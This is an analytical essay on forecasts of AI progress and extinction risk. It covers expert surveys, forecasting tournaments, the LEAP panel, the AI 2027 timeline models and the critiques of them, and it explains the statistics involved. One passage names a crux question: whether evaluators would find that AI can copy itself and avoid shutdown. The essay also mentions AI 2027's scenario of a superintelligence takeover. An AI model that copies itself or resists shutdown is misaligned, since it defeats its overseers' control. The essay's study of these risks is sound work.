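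*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from Grace's survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of entering a number, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys. But the audience was self-selected, which probably explains much of the gap.

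We can't tell from this which group is right. People who already think the risk is high are more likely to go into AI safety, which partly explains why people in the field agree. But they have also spent more time on the question than most AI researchers, and the AI researchers' slow forecast for mathematics is a reason not to treat their median as neutral.

AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable. It defends the survey mainly as a test of the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey refutes that assumption regardless of what the 85% who did not respond think, because even with the wording that produced the least concern, about a thousand published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

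## Forecasting tournaments and how their AI predictions turned out

The AI researchers in Grace's survey lost nothing if their forecasts were wrong. Organisers of forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, and they include questions that resolve within a few years so they can check the answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made, debated and revised their forecasts in four stages, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

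Sources differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably swapped, because the tournament's public data contain answers from 88 superforecasters to the question on AI extinction alone.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave about 3%. Estimates varied widely within both groups. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

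Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 should give a high probability for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

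### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they turned out. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

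| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

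The four surprises are not independent, though, because faster progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. A 2.3% event is surprising, but it is much weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a 1-in-32,000 event.

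The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Adjusting all their forecasts to assume faster progress would have improved the ones about AI but made these worse.

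Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two rules that require no judgement: assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

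Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, had found something similar in an earlier study of political forecasting. According to *Long range subjective probability*, experts in that study struggled to do better than specialists from other fields and to beat base rates for changes of leader, although reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Some of the questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 did not fully resolve until 2022.

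Nobody can yet score estimates of extinction risk by 2100, so the institute checked whether people who did well on the 38 short-range questions tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gave governments no reason to favour either the low or the high estimates.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Few of the questions were about AI, and someone who is good at predicting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI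 models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but a model's score on resolved questions is weak evidence about the accuracy of its estimates for 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to find out why. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the 11 concerned participants, who were experts. The institute reported the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and the researchers later published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

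The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. During it, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. The institute had recruited participants because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

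The two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. The institute found that each could summarise the other's arguments well, though a reader commented that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If we assume that a catastrophe requires such a system, the sceptics' implied chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is 0.12/90, or about 0.13%, and the concerned group's is 20/88, or about 23%. The sceptics' estimate would therefore hardly change if they became certain that powerful AI will arrive this century.

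The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These estimates are close partly because the question covered a large fall in population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. But the sceptics spread their probability over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

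The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would close the gap between the median pair by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or 5%. They add that there is probably no single question that could be expected to close most of the gap, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

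Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux in the disagreement over extinction risk. People on both sides could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and keep roughly the same estimate of the risk, which limits what we can infer about extinction from the Olympiad result.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. In the comments on the institute's post, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to argue this way because they can't cite a precedent. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting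 records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. That failure would be more convincing evidence if the superforecasters' record covered comparable events, but it comes mainly from short-range geopolitical questions, and their AI forecasts in the tournament were poor.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has asked a standing panel new questions about AI every month. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts.

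For a numerical question, each person gives a middle forecast and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. The researchers turn each person's numbers into a probability distribution, mix the distributions together, and divide the variance of the mixture into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasters' means.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within their forecasts is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with the 10 points either expert alone would report.

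The real panel is close to this example. Across all the numerical questions, individual forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51%. Disagreement can also account for a larger share at later dates. In forecasts of the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist, it accounts for 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030.

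Neither part includes errors that all the forecasters share. In 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best AI score was then 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts had a middle forecast of at least 90%. According to Todd, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so about three-quarters of the experts' middle forecasts for 2030 were already too low.

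Forecasts for programming had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one, for a total of three. Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set of that size. The experts underestimated progress by either figure, but with so few problems the size of their error is uncertain.

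*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

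The 2050 date assumes the event that the experts gave only an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

The panel's questions often ask what its own members will say, so that the Forecasting Research Institute can score the answers. Murphy and colleagues first misreported the answers to one such question, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description. An expert could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. After readers pointed out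 the mistake, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Whether to correct for past underestimates

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark results. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

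Todd also predicted slower progress than occurred, and gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd had treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, because both add two points. If scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% instead corresponds to one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and forecast more accurately afterward.

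Skilled forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should make that revision now. The panel may not meet this standard. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both its experts and its superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. In the spring survey, they also forecast AI's time horizon at the end of 2026, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

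One reason to distrust the pattern is that forecasts of dates can be proved too late sooner than they can be proved too early. If someone predicts a milestone for 2040 and AI reaches it in 2026, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until after 2040. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2026 and a median date of 2040. About ten will happen by 2026, and all ten will look like underestimates of AI progress. This could exaggerate the importance of the Olympiad medal. It could do the same for a Millennium Prize problem, which the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve by 2040. It does not explain the errors on questions with a fixed date, such as the tournament's question about the MATH score.

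The choice of forecasts also matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had missed by predicting too much progress too soon, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects bold claims and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right. The two scorecards therefore conflict less than they seem to.

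Scores can also go out of date quickly. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* grades a set of bullish forecasts made in 2024. It scores AI revenue as well behind the forecast of about $100 billion a year, since the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Todd's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, from a few months later, would have made that forecast look much better.

Even if forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, there is no obvious way to calculate a correction. The experts expected AI to take about five and a half years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took at most about 14 months. If AGI also arrived in about a fifth of the time the panel expects, its forecast would move from 2050 to 2031. But a correction based on the GDP and employment forecasts, which have held up so far, would leave the date at 2050.

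The larger correction is probably too large, because FrontierMath measures an ability that improved unusually fast, while the panel's date for AGI, like the survey's date for every task, depends on the slowest abilities. Making no correction would also be hard to defend after the time-horizon forecast, which the panel made already knowing about most of its earlier misses. Planners should therefore put the chance of AGI by 2039 somewhat above the panel's 20%, but the scores do not show how far above.

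## AI 2027 and the revision of a published forecast

People who answer surveys or join panels can give a date without explaining it, but someone who builds a forecasting model has to write down what drives progress, how fast it happens and what level of capability counts as arrival. Anyone can then change an assumption and see how far the date moves. The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

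In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then research at a leading company, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. Humanity survives in only one of the story's two endings. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. The group thought progress would probably be slower than in the story. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and the story was closer to an 80th-percentile fast case.

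### From a trend to a date

The group's early forecasts depended heavily on METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR collects software tasks, works out how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

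If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a target is

t = d × log₂(H*/H₀),

where d is the doubling time, H₀ is today's horizon and H* is the target. The logarithm counts how many doublings are left. The table starts from 3 hours, close to the 80% horizon METR published in spring 2026.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 23 months | 41 months |
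| One working year (2,000 hours) | 38 months | 66 months |

Choosing a working year instead of a working month as the target adds more than a year to the forecast at the faster rate, nearly as much as switching to the slower rate would add. More measurements can narrow the estimate of the doubling time, but the target is a judgement about how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers or researchers.

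The rate of growth is also uncertain. METR's first data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent trend at 10 times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) calculated that the older trend would bring the 50% horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own month-old forecasts for programming already looked much too conservative.

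Today's horizon matters less because the formula takes its logarithm. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. But METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

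To get an interval, modellers replace each number in the formula with a range of plausible values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated dates are the ends of an 80% interval. This interval accounts for uncertainty in the inputs but not for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

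### A curve that reaches infinity

Criticism focused mainly on the formula. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the group's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The group had forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each assigned a probability of about 40% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

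With a first doubling of T₀ months, n doublings on this curve take

t = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

The group's central value for T₀ was 4.5 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches but never exceeds 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

Such a curve makes the choice of target much less important. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months (250 hours), while Lifland thought it would need ten working years (20,000 hours). The simulations started from a horizon of 15 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's target after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI would reach them after 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold disagreement about the target would move the date by only eight months. These figures exclude any further speed-up from AI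 doing AI research, which the model adds separately.

The starting point makes little difference either. According to titotal, the curve would reach a time horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029 even if it started at a nanosecond. When a Reddit user ran the group's full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median arrival moved only to 2035, and the most common result was still the middle of 2026.

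The group had offered two reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. For people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length might also have no finite horizon, although the group was unsure about this argument. Titotal doubts that the first reason applies to AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Neither reason implies a figure of 10%, yet the original simulation used exactly 10% in every run.

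Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. But by 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model. In their preferred method, the forecasters had typed in the date when AI would master a benchmark, although they described fitting a curve to the benchmark's scores.

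Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded the point about the graph, agreed that the write-up had been unclear about the benchmark, and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they kept their main conclusion. They argued that nobody could yet test every part of such a model without leaving out very important factors, and that theirs was still the "least bad" model available. They said that removing the faster-than-exponential curve would significantly lower the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 but leave it above 10%. A revised version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

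Titotal was right that the curve came from judgement, not data. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's critique, calls the critique phenomenal, and its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. But the critique does not show that the true date is late. Titotal's own alternative curve reaches a horizon of a few months by 2030, longer than the 1.5 months Jurkovic thought sufficient. The critique is a reason to widen the interval in both directions.

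### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire programming staff. During the second, AI catches up in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs short of computing power.

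The simulation draws values for the growth of computing power, the difficulty of finding new ideas, the rate at which research taste improves, and many other quantities. The group had data for only some of these and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. With the group's central values, the date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the change came from new equations for how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it, and a smaller part came from new data about AI.

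With Lifland's own inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the automated coder was no more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model and moved to later dates.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again because AI had improved faster at programming over the previous three to five months than the group expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

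By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures, revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time left is then

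5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The estimate of 2 was very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. The METR range was probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 4 in the formula gives an automated coder after 13 months, in autumn 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 gives one after 44 months, in spring 2030.

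All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

The three authors also disagreed with one another. The table shows when each expected an automated coder.

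| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same model, and their 10% dates are within five months of one another, but their 90% dates are four decades apart. Some of the difference comes from how much each author trusts the model. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

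### Conditioning on a surprise

In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of the factor reaching 1.7 by November below 4%.

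The group then filtered its simulation, keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Each run continues past that month, so the remaining runs gave a new distribution of dates for a superhuman AI researcher, with a median of February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because in most of the runs kept by the first filter, the speed-up had grown faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out further speed-up from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

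Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Each gives a probability between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder, an easier milestone, before 2030.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from data if the model is right. But a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the group had given a 10% chance that its model was badly mistaken, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 40% chance in that case and a 4% chance otherwise. After seeing the speed-up, the probability that the model was mistaken should rise from 10% to

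(0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%.

The filtered runs all come from the original model, so they can't show what would happen if that model were wrong. The group looked for errors in the model that might explain the surprise but reached no firm conclusions. The filter also assumes the factor of 1.7 is correct, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

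Other evidence from the same month suggests later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, a forecast that started from OpenAI's real work would reach any given target about 20 months later. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Slower growth would make the delay longer.

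Naam's data and METR's report do not directly conflict. They concern different companies, and AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks while failing at long, messy ones. But the group's forecast for 2027 requires a company to be able to dismiss its human researchers, which it could not do if its AI still failed at the long, messy tasks.

### Poor calibration or proper learning

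Lifland's median date for the automation of coding was 2030 in April 2025, mid-2032 in December 2025 and January 2030 in August 2026. In November 2026 he moved it to a much earlier date. Part of this movement comes from changes in what was being forecast. The 2025 milestone, a superhuman coder, was somewhat harder to reach than the automated coder that replaced it. Since August, the group has also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

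Large revisions can be reasonable, because someone who is unsure whether a milestone will come in 2027 or 2085 should expect new evidence to move their estimate a long way. The direction of the revisions should not be predictable, though. The group does better on this than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because it has moved its dates both earlier and later.

Consistent beliefs also limit how much a forecast should change. On average, the square of the next change in the mean date should not exceed the variance of the current forecast. Lifland's interval is so wide that a shift of two or three years fits easily inside it. Kokotajlo's August interval was only a little over three years wide, which leaves much less room for such a shift.

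The December 2025 revision is the clearest sign of overconfidence. Most of it came from new equations that the group could in principle have written in April. The April model's interval had therefore left out a source of error of several years, much as titotal had argued. Lifland had partly allowed for this by choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the model's December 2028 date will have been closer.

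The same difficulty affects older forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project counts him among the forecasters whose early predictions have held up well, but that judgment depends on which date is used.

The events in *AI 2027* provide a more direct test because the scenario made predictions for each year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%. This is a good result for a scenario that its authors considered faster than likely.

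But AI's effect on the speed of research, the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion, lagged well behind the other measures in August. In November the group judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. Either the effect jumped in three months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. This is a reason to doubt how well anyone can measure it, and a forecast that depends on it will probably keep changing.

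Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical predictions held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. It correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves, for example, and the size of the largest training run of 2024. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

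The group now avoids much of the political forecasting by assuming that nobody slows development down. A government that uses the forecast has to account for political decisions that could slow development, which lowers the estimated chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

On balance, the revisions seem to reflect real learning from forecasts that were initially too narrow. One result with a chance below 4% would not prove that the forecasts were too narrow, especially since the group singled it out because it was surprising. But that result and a shift of several years, which came mainly from new equations, together suggest that planners should use wider intervals than the model produces and keep substantial probability on both 2027 and the 2030s.

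### Kokotajlo and Erdil

People who have followed the same evidence closely still disagree. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He gives Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50% and Erdil's as about 20%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% for the next three years.

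The difference comes from what they think will happen once AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards. Remaining weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. Without many more chips, this acceleration would require AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use the computers it already has. Erdil describes this possibility, known as a software-only singularity, as something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the evidence for it is too weak to justify a high probability.

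Better AI does better research, but each further improvement is harder to find, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities after full automation takes six months. Ten doublings then take 27 months if each takes 20% less time than the one before, or 13 years if each takes 20% more. Today's pace could be identical in both cases, so we can't infer from METR's finding which one we are in. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) likewise says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

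Erdil is sceptical of an early explosion but still takes AI seriously, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The two men agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough that governments need a realistic plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence safe might require a global treaty.

Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicts AI that year that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's forecast implies at least as much progress as Erdil's, so success at games and laundry would not settle their disagreement. Even whether the explosion has happened by the end of 2028 will be only modest evidence. If it has, that will favour a 50% forecast over a 20% forecast by 2.5 to 1, and if it has not, that will favour the 20% forecast by 1.6 to 1.

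## Probabilities drawn from arguments: collider safety and Carlsmith's estimate

Kokotajlo and Erdil could argue about trends in data, but no trend shows how likely superintelligence is to end in catastrophe, so anyone who estimates that probability has to reason from premises. Physicists had the same problem before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and nobody could estimate the chance of that by counting past cases.

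Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

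P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so an even smaller figure in the report would change nothing. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the collider, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of 10⁻⁹, the reader's answer is still one in a million.

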